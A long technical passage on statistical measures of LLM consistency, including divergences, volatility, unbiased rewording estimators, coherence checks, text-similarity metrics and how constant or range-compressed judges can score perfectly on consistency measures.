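$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_a p_a\log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a}+\frac12\sum_a q_a\log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a},\qquad m_a=\frac{p_a+q_a}{2}$$

Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, it is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average information, in bits, that the model's answer gives about which wording was used, if a coin toss decides the wording. In the example, the divergence is ½(0.105 + 0.078) = 0.091 bits, and its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is also 0.30.

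That match is a coincidence. If the probability of "yes" falls from 1 to 0.7, total variation is still 0.30, but the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.41. If it falls from 0.65 to 0.35, the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.26, even though the most likely answer has changed. The Jensen-Shannon distance is more sensitive to changes near certainty, whereas total variation depends only on the size of the change.

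Each half of the Jensen-Shannon formula is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure that researchers could also apply to *p* and *q* directly. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they often don't because the Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit. The study compares a model's next-token probabilities with and without information about the user's identity. A word from a culturally specific film title may be likely in one case and almost impossible in the other, which can make the divergence very large. If the word's probabilities are one half and one in a million, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about 9 bits in one direction, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.31 bits and can never exceed 1.

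The square root of the divergence is useful because it obeys the triangle inequality, as *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on faster text generation, notes. The distance from A to C is therefore never longer than the route through B. Suppose a model always says "yes" under one wording, half the time under a second, and never under a third. The divergence is 0.31 from the first to the second, 0.31 from the second to the third, and 1 from the first to the third, so the direct route is longer than the detour. The square roots are 0.56, 0.56 and 1, which make the direct route shorter.

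Papers also use different logarithms. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses base 2, which gives bits and a maximum of 1. *Confidence Without Cause* uses the natural logarithm, which gives nats and a maximum of ln 2, or 0.69. The change from 0.9 to 0.6 is therefore 0.091 in bits or 0.063 in nats, and papers that take the square root would report 0.30 or 0.25.

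The value-question study by Moore and colleagues shows how easily units and square roots can confuse a reader. To compare more than two wordings, they find the centroid, which is the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all of them, and average each wording's distance from it. They print the formula for the divergence with a range from 0 to 1, which implies bits and no square root. For a model that flips from a certain "yes" to a certain "no", that formula gives 0.31. They state a maximum of about 0.46, which matches the square root of the divergence in nats, so they probably computed that instead.

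Even when the units are clear, a distance of 0.57 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation of 0.57 between GPT-5's labels for speeches and human labels, using the detailed categories. Human labels differed from one another by 0.45, and randomised model labels differed from the human ones by 0.75. GPT-5 was therefore more than halfway from random labelling to the level of agreement among humans.

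These measures all assume a short list of possible answers. *Confidence Without Cause* points out that for open-ended answers, estimating the distribution takes either repeated sampling or token probabilities restricted to a fixed vocabulary, and both add computation and error. The study's main measure is instead how far the log-probability of the verified answer drops between versions, which takes less computation but requires an answer key.

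### When the answers have an order

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence ignore the order of the answers, so a shift from 4 to 5 counts the same as a shift from 4 to 1. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) still applies Jensen-Shannon divergence to security surveys that include ordered Likert scales. It also uses a chi-square divergence, which divides each squared difference by the share of people who chose that option. A nine-point gap adds 0.08 if 10% of people and 19% of the model's answers choose the option, but 0.81 if those shares are 1% and 10%. An option that few people choose can therefore dominate the result, wherever it sits on the scale.

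The earth mover's distance takes order into account. If we picture each distribution as a pile of earth along the scale, it is the least total amount of earth times distance that turns one pile into the other. With *F(k)* as the share of marks at or below *k*, on a scale from 1 to *K*,

$$W(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|F_p(k)-F_q(k)|$$

The table compares these measures for three invented pairs of wordings, with marks from 1 to 5.

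| First wording | Second wording | Difference of means | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | Half 4, half 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Always 4 | Half 4, half 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Always 3 | Half 1, half 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the earth mover's distance both separates the first two rows and detects the change in the third. It assumes that the steps between marks are equal, which is doubtful for verbal scales. The difference of means makes the same assumption and misses the change in the third row, but it is much easier to estimate from a few runs.

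### Volatility

Volatility is the spread of a model's answers to the same prompt. For numerical marks, the usual measure is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose a judge marks a text five times and gives 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The mean is 4 and the squared deviations add up to 2. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. When the answers are labels instead of numbers, flip rate and entropy measure the spread.

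The range, the highest mark minus the lowest, is 2 in this example. It is easy to explain, but it grows with the number of runs. A judge that gives a 4 in 80% of runs, a 3 in 10% and a 5 in 10% has an average range of 0.8 over five runs and 2.0 over fifty.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 0.71/4 = 0.18. It suits quantities with a true zero, such as weights, but most rating scales have none. If we relabel a 1 to 7 scale as −3 to 3, the same five marks become −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is still 0.71, but their mean is now zero, so the coefficient is undefined even though the judge has not changed.

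A small standard deviation may also reflect where on the scale a judge's marks lie. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of marks with mean μ can't exceed μ(1 − μ). A judge that averages 0.5 can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5, but one that averages 0.95 can reach only 0.22. Comparing judges by volatility therefore favours a lenient judge over one whose marks average near the middle of the scale.

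Not all authors use "volatility" in this sense. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) uses it loosely for unpredictable decisions and computes an average distance between pairs of answers. For repeats of a single prompt, this average is closely related to volatility in the sense used here, and the relation is exact when the distance is squared.

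### How spread turns into distance

Let *X* be one answer to the first wording of a question and *Y* one answer to the second, from separate runs. The average square of any random quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. For *X* − *Y*, the mean is the difference of the two means, and because the runs are independent, the variance is the sum of the two variances. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-Y)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

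The first term on the right measures the effect of the rewording on the average answer, and the other two measure volatility. Suppose a judge gives marks between 0 and 1, with the same mean and a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2) under both wordings. The expected squared distance is 0 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, even though the rewording did not change the mean or the variance.

If the rewording shifts the mean by 0.1, the distance between single answers rises only from 0.08 to 0.09. A shift of that size is hard to detect from this distance, but it could easily decide whether a text passes a threshold.

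The identity also covers yes-or-no answers if we write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, because the squared difference is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, the variances are 0.09 and 0.24, and the expected mismatch rate is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.42. A study that took one sampled answer per wording would report 42% disagreement, most of it due to volatility. Asking the second wording twice would produce mismatches in 48% of pairs, more than changing the wording does.

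The 0.42 figure measures how often two users with differently worded questions will get different answers, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the wording matters.

### Removing the noise from the estimate

Averaging several runs of each wording reduces the noise without eliminating it. Let *X̄* and *Ȳ* be the averages of *n* runs each. An average of *n* independent runs has 1/*n* of the variance of a single run, so the same identity gives

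$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar X-\bar Y)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]\right)^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}$$

The squared difference of the averages is therefore too large by the last term. For the judge with variances of 0.04, 20 runs per wording give an average squared difference of 0.08/20 = 0.004 when the true difference is 0. Taking the square root gives an apparent shift of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

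*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) derives the correction, which is to estimate the last term from the data and subtract it:

$$\hat D=(\bar X-\bar Y)^2-\frac{s_X^2+s_Y^2}{n}$$

Here *s²* is the sample variance with *n* − 1 in the denominator, as in the volatility example. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, and it needs at least two runs per wording. The researchers used it to test whether a model gives in to a threat against a stand-in goal as often as to an ordinary threat. Long prompts are expensive, so they had to compare the two probabilities using perhaps a few dozen runs per scenario.

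Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Redwood Research, later used the estimator on judges that rate critiques of philosophical and similar arguments. Models produced 398 lightly reworded critiques, and he approved each one by hand. He then sampled 20 to 40 ratings per wording, taking more from the judges whose ratings varied most. He calls a judge consistent if it gives two equivalent versions similar ratings on average, so a judge whose ratings vary a lot between runs can still score well. He also divides the result by how much the judge's ratings vary across the whole dataset, so that judges don't score well just by rating everything alike.

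The corrected estimate can be negative, even though it estimates a squared difference. Suppose four runs of one wording give 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and four runs of another give 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The averages are 0.65 and 0.60, so the naive estimate is 0.0025. The sample variances are 0.0167 and 0.0067, so the correction is 0.0058 and the corrected estimate is −0.0033. The result is negative because the gap between the averages is smaller than we would expect from noise alone.

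Replacing negative estimates with zero brings back part of the bias. When rewording has no effect and the averages are roughly normally distributed, about two estimates in three are negative, and the rest are positive and, on average, larger in magnitude. Setting the negative ones to zero would raise the average in the 20-run example from 0 to about 0.002, half of the original bias.

The estimate for a single pair of wordings is also noisy. In the same example, its standard deviation is about 0.006, more than half the 0.01 that a real shift of 0.1 would produce. The estimator becomes useful when averaged over many pairs. With 398 pairs like this one, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.0003. The surrogate-goals paper averages over 101 scenarios and estimates the uncertainty from how much the results differ between them.

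An absolute difference would be easier to interpret than a squared one, but Oesterheld is "pretty sure" that no unbiased estimator of it exists. We can prove this for yes-or-no answers. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of "yes" under the two wordings. With a fixed number of runs, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in *p* and *q*. Polynomials are smooth, but |*p* − *q*| has a kink where *p* equals *q*, so no polynomial can equal it everywhere. The drawback of squaring is that one pair with a shift of 0.4 counts as much as 16 pairs with a shift of 0.1.

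With two possible answers, |*p* − *q*| is also the total variation distance, so that distance has the same upward bias. If a model answers by coin toss under both wordings, the total variation between two sets of 20 runs averages 0.13, when the true value is 0. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) handles sampling error with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed answers to estimate how much the distance varies. This doesn't by itself remove the upward bias.

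*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* uses a permutation test to compare a model's choices among four options when it answers alone and in a group. The researchers shuffle the labels "alone" and "group" 20,000 times and compare the real difference with the differences that shuffling produces. The same test would work for comparing two wordings, because the shuffled data show how large a difference volatility alone can produce.

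### Answers that a rule ties together

We can also measure distance when answers should be related in some way other than being equal. For example, the probabilities that a label applies and that it doesn't should add up to 1. If a model gives 0.7 and 0.5, they add up to 1.2, so we can say that the answers are 0.2 away from consistent.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) builds a set of tests on this principle. Each item has three labels, A, B and C, exactly one of which applies. The model answers ten questions about each item. For each label, it answers whether the label applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth question is a choice among all three labels. The probabilities of the answers have to satisfy several equations. For instance, the probabilities for "A", "B" and "C" must add up to 1, and "not A" must get the same probability as "B or C". The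 sign of an error can also show a bias. If the probabilities for "A" and "not A" add up to more than 1 on average, the model leans towards "yes".

*Beyond Calibration* also warns that a model that answers near 0 or 1 has little room for error on this scale, so a more confident model looks more coherent. Suppose one model gives 0.98 and 0.04 to "A" and "not A", and another gives 0.60 and 0.50. The first model is off by 0.02 and the second by 0.10. But the first model's error is larger in relative terms. Given its answer to "A", its answer to "not A" should be 0.02 and is double that, while the second model's should be 0.40 and is a quarter more.

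Counting violations of probability coherence can make models look much less reliable than measuring the size of those violations does. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the probabilities that models give to pairs of statements, separately and conditionally on each other, could all come from one underlying distribution. For every model and subject area, at most 0.21% of pairs passed exactly. The paper also measures how far each set of nine probabilities lay from the nearest coherent set, and modest adjustments were typically enough. The pass rate is so low because exact coherence is nearly impossible for probabilities with ten or more digits, and most of the errors it detects are small.

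*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) applies such rules to philosophy, AI strategy and similar subjects, where answer keys are scarce. One of the index's three benchmarks, ACCoRD, tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent. For example, one instance of the model gives the probability of A, and another gives that of "A and B". The second probability must not be higher, because "A and B" can't happen without A. Since the instances are separate, the model can't see its first answer and adjust the second to fit.

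ACCoRD has close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, covering probabilities and orders of preference. Models wrote the constraints and an automated pipeline checked them. Only the 567 that the researchers approved by hand count towards the index, where ACCoRD has a weight of 20%. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to perfect consistency. In August 2026 the best models were still well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would reach it. GPT-4's score rests on partial data because it refused to fully answer 18% of the items.

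The announcement gives no formula for turning violations into a score, and the choice of formula would matter. Suppose a model's probabilities average 0.50 for A and 0.45 for "A and B", each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its average beliefs are coherent, but if the errors are roughly normal, a single pair of answers will rate "A and B" as more likely than A about 36% of the time. A score based on single answers would therefore mix volatility with incoherence, as single-answer distances do for rewordings.

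### Distances between texts

Comparing free-text answers requires a measure of how much their meanings differ. Embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors gives a similarity score, and one minus the cosine gives a distance.

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. It gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it, then matches the token with the most similar one in the other text. It averages these similarities over each text's tokens and combines the two averages. This lets "consumers prefer imported cars" count as similar to "people like foreign cars", although the two share only one word.

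Shrivastava and colleagues measured inconsistency as one minus BERTScore. They had five models from 2023 and 2024 play adviser to the American president in a fictional crisis over Taiwan. For each simulation, they sampled 20 recommendations at a temperature of 1 and averaged this distance over all 190 pairs. To interpret the result, they had GPT-4o mini edit ordinary answers in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average distance of 0.08, rearranging the text 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form 0.37. They took a distance of 0.25 or more as a sign that the meaning differs to some extent.

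All five models exceeded that threshold. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The threshold is less conservative than it seems, because each edited text differed from the original in only one way, while two independently written plans differ in both vocabulary and order. If those two effects simply added up, they would reach 0.08 + 0.17 = 0.25 with no change in meaning. The researchers also read the answers and found recommendations with little or nothing in common, which is better evidence of inconsistency than the scores exceeding the threshold.

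An entailment model predicts whether one text implies another. Semantic entropy uses one to group answers that imply each other, then computes the entropy over the groups. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 1.16 bits, however differently the seven are worded. This should handle negation better than BERTScore, but a single error by the entailment model can split or merge groups.

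### Checking the measures against people

In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested how well such measures match human judgment. They took 50 questions about short stories from the CoQA dataset and 50 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Three small open models from 2024 each answered about a third of these 100 prompts, ten times per prompt. The ten answers to each prompt form 45 pairs, so there were 4,500 pairs, of which 2,938 were unique. Each of 2,976 participants rated five pairs for similarity in meaning on a six-point scale.

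For each pair, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest to get a similarity *s*. The consistency of one response *rᵢ* is its average similarity to the other *m* − 1 responses:

$$C(r_i)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(r_i,r_j)$$

Averaging this over all ten responses gives the prompt's consistency. This is the semantic consistency formula given earlier for reworded questions, with people in place of the function *f*.

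The table gives the rank correlation between each automatic measure and the human ratings of pairs. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, and USE is an embedding model.

| Model and prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, story questions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma, user prompts | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama, story questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
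| Llama, user prompts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, story questions | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, user prompts | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The measures did worse on real users' prompts, which matter most in practice, than on the story questions in every case except BLEU on Mistral's answers. Wu and colleagues speculate that the field's focus on artificial test sets may be part of the reason. Answer length is another plausible cause, because short answers with the same meaning tend to use the same words. Gemma's and Llama's answers averaged 19 tokens on the story questions and about twice that or more on user prompts. Mistral wrote the longest answers to both kinds of prompt and had the lowest correlations in almost every case.

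Noise in the human ratings probably doesn't explain the gap. The raters reached an alpha of 0.72, but Wu and colleagues computed it after removing the highest and lowest ratings, which inflates agreement. Even if the true alpha were only 0.5, the formulas given earlier show that a measure could reach a correlation of roughly 0.87 with the average of three ratings, well above the 0.75 that the best measure reached over all pairs.

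For the consistency of a single response, the correlation of USE with human ratings rose to about 0.8, since averaging over nine pairs cancels some errors. Wu and colleagues also trained a predictor of the human scores that combines 16 statistics based on the model's token probabilities. It did about as well as USE (0.82 against 0.81). Once trained, it needs only one response per prompt, while the other methods need several, but it requires access to token probabilities. Its result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers seem to have split the data by response. The training set could then have included other responses to the same prompts, with similar consistency scores.

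## Why a judge that always gives the same answer scores perfectly

The constant judge in the invented example gives every text a 3. Its modal share and pairwise agreement are 1, and its entropy, its standard deviation and the distance between its answers are all 0. These are the best possible values, but its marks don't distinguish good texts from bad ones.

### The argument

The criticism of consistency measures can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

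1. A consistency measure compares only answers that should be equal.
2. A judge that gives every item the same answer makes those answers equal.
3. Such a judge's answers carry no information about the items.
4. So a judge can get a perfect consistency score with answers that carry no information.

The first premise holds for pairwise agreement, flip rates and raw distances, but not for Krippendorff's alpha, which also uses ratings of different items. The third can be made precise with entropy. The information that an answer carries about the item is

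$$I=H(\text{answer})-H(\text{answer}\mid\text{item})$$

The first term is the entropy of a judge's answers over the whole set of items, and the second is the average entropy of its answers when it judges the same item repeatedly. Suppose three judges sort essays into "pass" and "fail". The first always passes the better half, so the terms are 1 bit and 0 bits, and its verdict carries 1 bit of information. The second tosses a coin, so both terms are 1 bit and the information is 0. The third passes everything, so both terms are 0 and the information is 0. Self-consistency depends only on the second term, so the first and third judges both score perfectly.

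Trivial stability is high consistency that a judge achieves without regard to the item. A high consistency score can't rule it out, although this doesn't mean that highly consistent judges usually behave this way.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe this problem for judges that compare two responses. A judge that always prefers the response in position A would get a perfect score for repeatability and have the largest possible position bias. They tested 21 judges and found a milder form of this in two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both had repeatability above 0.95, although all runs used temperature zero, which makes high repeatability easy to get. When the judges saw each pair in both orders, and assuming the bias was towards A, Qwen chose position A 69% of the time and Gemini 62.5%. Leaving ties aside, a judge that ignored position would choose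 A exactly half the time. Qwen must therefore have chosen the same position in both orders for at least 38% of pairs, and Gemini for at least 25%.

A judge that always gives the same answer still scores perfectly when the measure corrects for noise between runs. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how often each of 25 judges gives the same verdict under two wordings of the instructions, then subtracts the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts. A constant judge gets 1 − 1 = 0, meaning that rewording doesn't reduce its agreement. The paper does not interpret the result for any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, but a constant judge passes this threshold too.

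They point out that a judge that gets every item wrong, but gives the same answer under both wordings, scores 1.0, and they say this is intended because correctness is a separate question. A judge that always says "yes" has a different fault, because we can't recover the right answers from its verdicts, as we could by reversing the yes-or-no verdicts of a judge that is always wrong.

### A baseline with perfect consistency

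Elazar and colleagues included a constant baseline in their 2021 study of BERT and similar models. For each relation, such as a person's birthplace, the baseline gives the most common answer in the dataset, whichever person the question names. They note that it is perfectly consistent "by construction". They compare it in a table with four of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every wording |
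|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% |

The last column is meant to reward accuracy and consistency together, but three of the real models score lower on it than the baseline. The baseline does well where one answer is very common, and when it gets a fact right, it gets it right in every wording.

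Reporting the baseline takes little effort and shows how much of each score a model could get without using any information about the individual items. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* keeps the combined measure, on which the largest LLaMA model scores 43%, but its main results don't include a constant baseline.

### Ratings in a narrow range

A judge can also lower its raw inconsistency by using only a small part of the scale. If it squeezes all its marks into a tenth of their former range, every difference between marks shrinks to a tenth and every squared difference to a hundredth. Measured by squared distance, the judge looks a hundred times more consistent, though it ranks the texts exactly as before.

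Real judges compress their ratings into a narrow range. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that judges rating single responses from 1 to 10 often rated the preferred response in a pair above 8 and the rejected one only slightly lower. Prompts can also cause this. Oesterheld tested a judge under randomly generated prompts, some of which contained only examples with very low ratings. He worried that the judge would rate everything low under those prompts, giving them excellent consistency scores.

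A judge that keeps its marks within a narrow range differs from one that always gives the same mark, because the order of its marks can still carry information. To measure how well his judges matched expert ratings, Oesterheld used a ranking error that range compression doesn't affect. A judge could score every critique between 0.1 and 0.2 and still have no error if it put them in the right order. But if it had to round to tenths, every critique would get 0.1 or 0.2, and most of the ranking would be lost to ties.

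*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures these ties with a tie rate, the share of pairs of different responses in a group that get exactly the same score. This is pairwise agreement applied to different responses instead of repeated runs. A useful judge should have high agreement between runs and a low tie rate between responses of different quality, but the constant judge has 100% on both.

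Another approach is to give the judge a fixed point on the scale. In the benchmark *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), twelve models wrote analogies and graded one another's work from 1 to 10. When every prompt included a reference submission with a stated mark of 7, the gap between the work of the eight best models and that of the four worst more than doubled relative to the spread of the average marks. This helps with bunching near the top of the scale, but it didn't separate the models within either group.

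### Dividing by the spread

Oesterheld's repair is to divide a judge's inconsistency by the variance of its ratings across the whole dataset:

$$N=\frac{\text{average squared shift under rewording}}{\text{variance of ratings across the dataset}}$$

He estimates the numerator with the unbiased method described earlier. A small shift then counts for more if the judge hardly distinguishes between items.

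| | Judge with a narrow range | Judge with a wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Marks spread evenly over | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0 to 1 |
| Shift when a text is reworded | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Raw inconsistency | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Variance across the dataset | 0.00083 | 0.083 |
| Normalised inconsistency | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Marks spread evenly over a range of width *w* have a variance of *w*²/12, which gives the fourth row. The narrow judge looks 25 times more consistent before the division and four times less consistent after it. The ordering after the division makes more sense, because rewording moves the narrow judge's marks by a fifth of its range and the wide judge's by a tenth.

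Alpha is also one minus a ratio of inconsistency to spread, because with squared differences the expected disagreement is exactly twice the variance of the pooled ratings. For the careful judge, the variance is 2.29 and the expected disagreement is 4.57. Unlike Oesterheld's numerator, alpha's numerator counts ordinary variation between runs as inconsistency.

For the constant judge, both ratios are 0/0, which is undefined. An undefined result is better than a perfect score, but when a judge is almost constant, a single rating can change alpha greatly. Suppose a judge rates 100 texts twice and gives every text a 3 both times, except for one that gets a 3 and then a 4. The observed disagreement is 1/100. Of the 19,900 possible pairs of ratings, 199 differ, so the expected disagreement is also 1/100, and alpha is 0. If that text had got a 4 both times, alpha would be 1.

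Changing the rating scale can even make alpha negative. Suppose a judge gives all 100 texts a 3 out of 5 and then a 6 out of 10, which the linear mapping turns into 3.22. The two marks for each text always differ, but only about half of all pairs of marks in the pool do, so alpha is −0.99. If the second mark had converted to exactly 3, alpha would have been undefined. Because alpha can be almost anything for a nearly constant judge, a tie rate or a plain table of the marks is more useful.

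### How to game the division

Dividing by the variance rewards a judge for spreading out its marks, whatever the reason. Oesterheld himself raises the objection that a judge can increase its variance by often giving 0 or 1, which he suggests might even make it easier to be consistent.

Whether the trick works depends on how the judge arrives at its extreme marks. Suppose the wide-range judge's marks are each replaced with a random 1 or 0, where the chance of a 1 equals the old mark. A text that used to get 0.7 would then get a 1 in 70% of runs and a 0 in the rest. The average ratings would not change, so the numerator would still be 0.01. But the variance of single ratings would triple to 0.25, so the normalised inconsistency would fall from 0.12 to 0.04.

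Suppose the judge instead rounds every mark to 0 or 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. A shift of 0.1 moves a tenth of the texts across the cut-off, and each of their marks changes by a full point. The average squared shift is therefore 0.1, and the normalised inconsistency rises to 0.40. For a judge like this one, rounding to the extremes increases normalised inconsistency whenever the shift is less than a third of the scale.

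Dividing by the variance of the items' average ratings can block the random trick, because this variance measures the spread between items without the variation between runs. Oesterheld's description, "variance in overall scores across the whole dataset", fits either this variance or the variance of single ratings. The choice matters most for a judge that gives every text a 0 or a 1 by coin toss. Its average rating is the same for every text, so the numerator is 0. Dividing by the variance of single ratings gives 0/0.25, or perfect consistency. Dividing by the variance of the average ratings gives 0/0, the same as for the constant judge.

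The extreme judge in the invented example scores well even on the stricter version. It gives the four texts 5, 1, 5 and 1, and repeats those marks exactly, so its alpha is 1 and its between-item spread is large. Yet the correlation between its marks and the true merits of 1, 2, 4 and 5 is −0.32. A real judge could behave this way if its marks depended on something stable but irrelevant, such as whether a text has headings. Dividing by the spread can show that a judge hardly distinguishes between texts, but not that it distinguishes between them for the wrong reason.

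Measuring consistency by correlation has the same limit. Nordfors repeated his test with the reference submission marked 5, 6, 7 and 8, and correlated each judge's ratings across the four versions. Correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale, so range compression doesn't affect it, and it is undefined for a judge that always gives the same rating. GPT-4.1-mini scored 6.97 for this consistency, on a scale where Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the reference submission, had 7. But it scored only 1.66 for factual competence, which measures how well a judge's factual ratings match those of the other models. The two scores cover partly different criteria, so they can differ without contradiction. Nordfors concludes that consistency can't establish that a judge's ratings are true.

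### Cohen's kappa and its paradox

When answers are labels instead of numbers, researchers often use Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement. It compares two raters, or two runs of the same judge:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of items on which they agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

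Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on the same 100 items in two runs. It says "yes" both times on 90 items, "yes" then "no" on five, and "no" then "yes" on the other five. The two runs agree on 90% of items. The judge says "yes" 95% of the time in each run, so chance agreement is 90.5%, as in Haldar and Hockenmaier's two-label example. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = −0.05. If the 90 matching verdicts were split evenly between "yes" and "no", chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

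High agreement with low kappa is known as the kappa paradox. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates it with two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 with the real ratings, where 52 of the agreements were "yes" and one was "no". It rose to 0.77 when the paper changed the split to 27 and 26. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automatic summaries of court judgments, ratings of the summaries' form agreed exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11.

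Some statisticians recommend replacing kappa in such cases. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, assumes that chance agreement on two labels is always 0.5, which gives 2*p_o* − 1. Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers, so chance agreement shrinks as one label becomes more common. In the example with 90 double "yes" verdicts, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases.

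Both alternatives bring back the problem that chance correction was supposed to solve. A judge that always says "yes" has *p_o* = 1 and π = 1, so its PABAK and AC1 are both 1. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* similarly finds that AC1 stays very close to the raw agreement when raters agree on only one of the two labels. This is welcome if the raters are skilled and the label really is very common, but wrong if they say "yes" out of habit.

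Kappa's low value in the example is therefore defensible. The judge never said "no" to the same item in both runs, so there is no evidence that it can recognise items that deserve a "no". There is also no proof that it can't, because the set may have contained very few such items. Kappa depends on the items as well as the judge, so the same judge could get a much higher kappa on a more varied set.

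Norman and colleagues used kappa to compare 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot conversations. For every judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, exact agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, but balance lowers chance agreement, as the examples above show, rather than raising it as they say. Ties are a more likely explanation, because their exact agreement leaves out comparisons that people called ties and their kappa seems to include them. If a fifth of the human verdicts were ties and a judge never declared one, 85% agreement on the rest would give a kappa of about 0.47, close to the roughly 0.48 they report for a judge with 85% agreement.

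### Agents that always fail

The same problem affects measures for agents. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and compute the share of runs that succeed, *p̂*. The variance of a success-or-failure result is *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. They divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, so each task's score is 1 − 4*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) = (2*p̂* − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average of this score over all tasks.

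With five runs, a task gets a perfect score of 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds once or four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds two or three times. The formula equals 2*A* − 1, where *A* is *p̂*² + (1 − *p̂*)², the probability that two results drawn from the observed runs match. Outcome consistency is therefore PABAK applied to repeated runs of the same agent, and it gives constant behaviour a perfect score for the same reason.

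Rabanser and colleagues chose this scaling to separate consistency from ability. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, and the other has a 60% chance on every task. The first scores 1 and the second 0.04 in the long run, although sampling noise raises the second's average to 0.23 with only five runs per task. Operators can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but they can't predict when the second will fail. A perfect score for an agent that always fails makes some sense for the same reason, since its failures are predictable.

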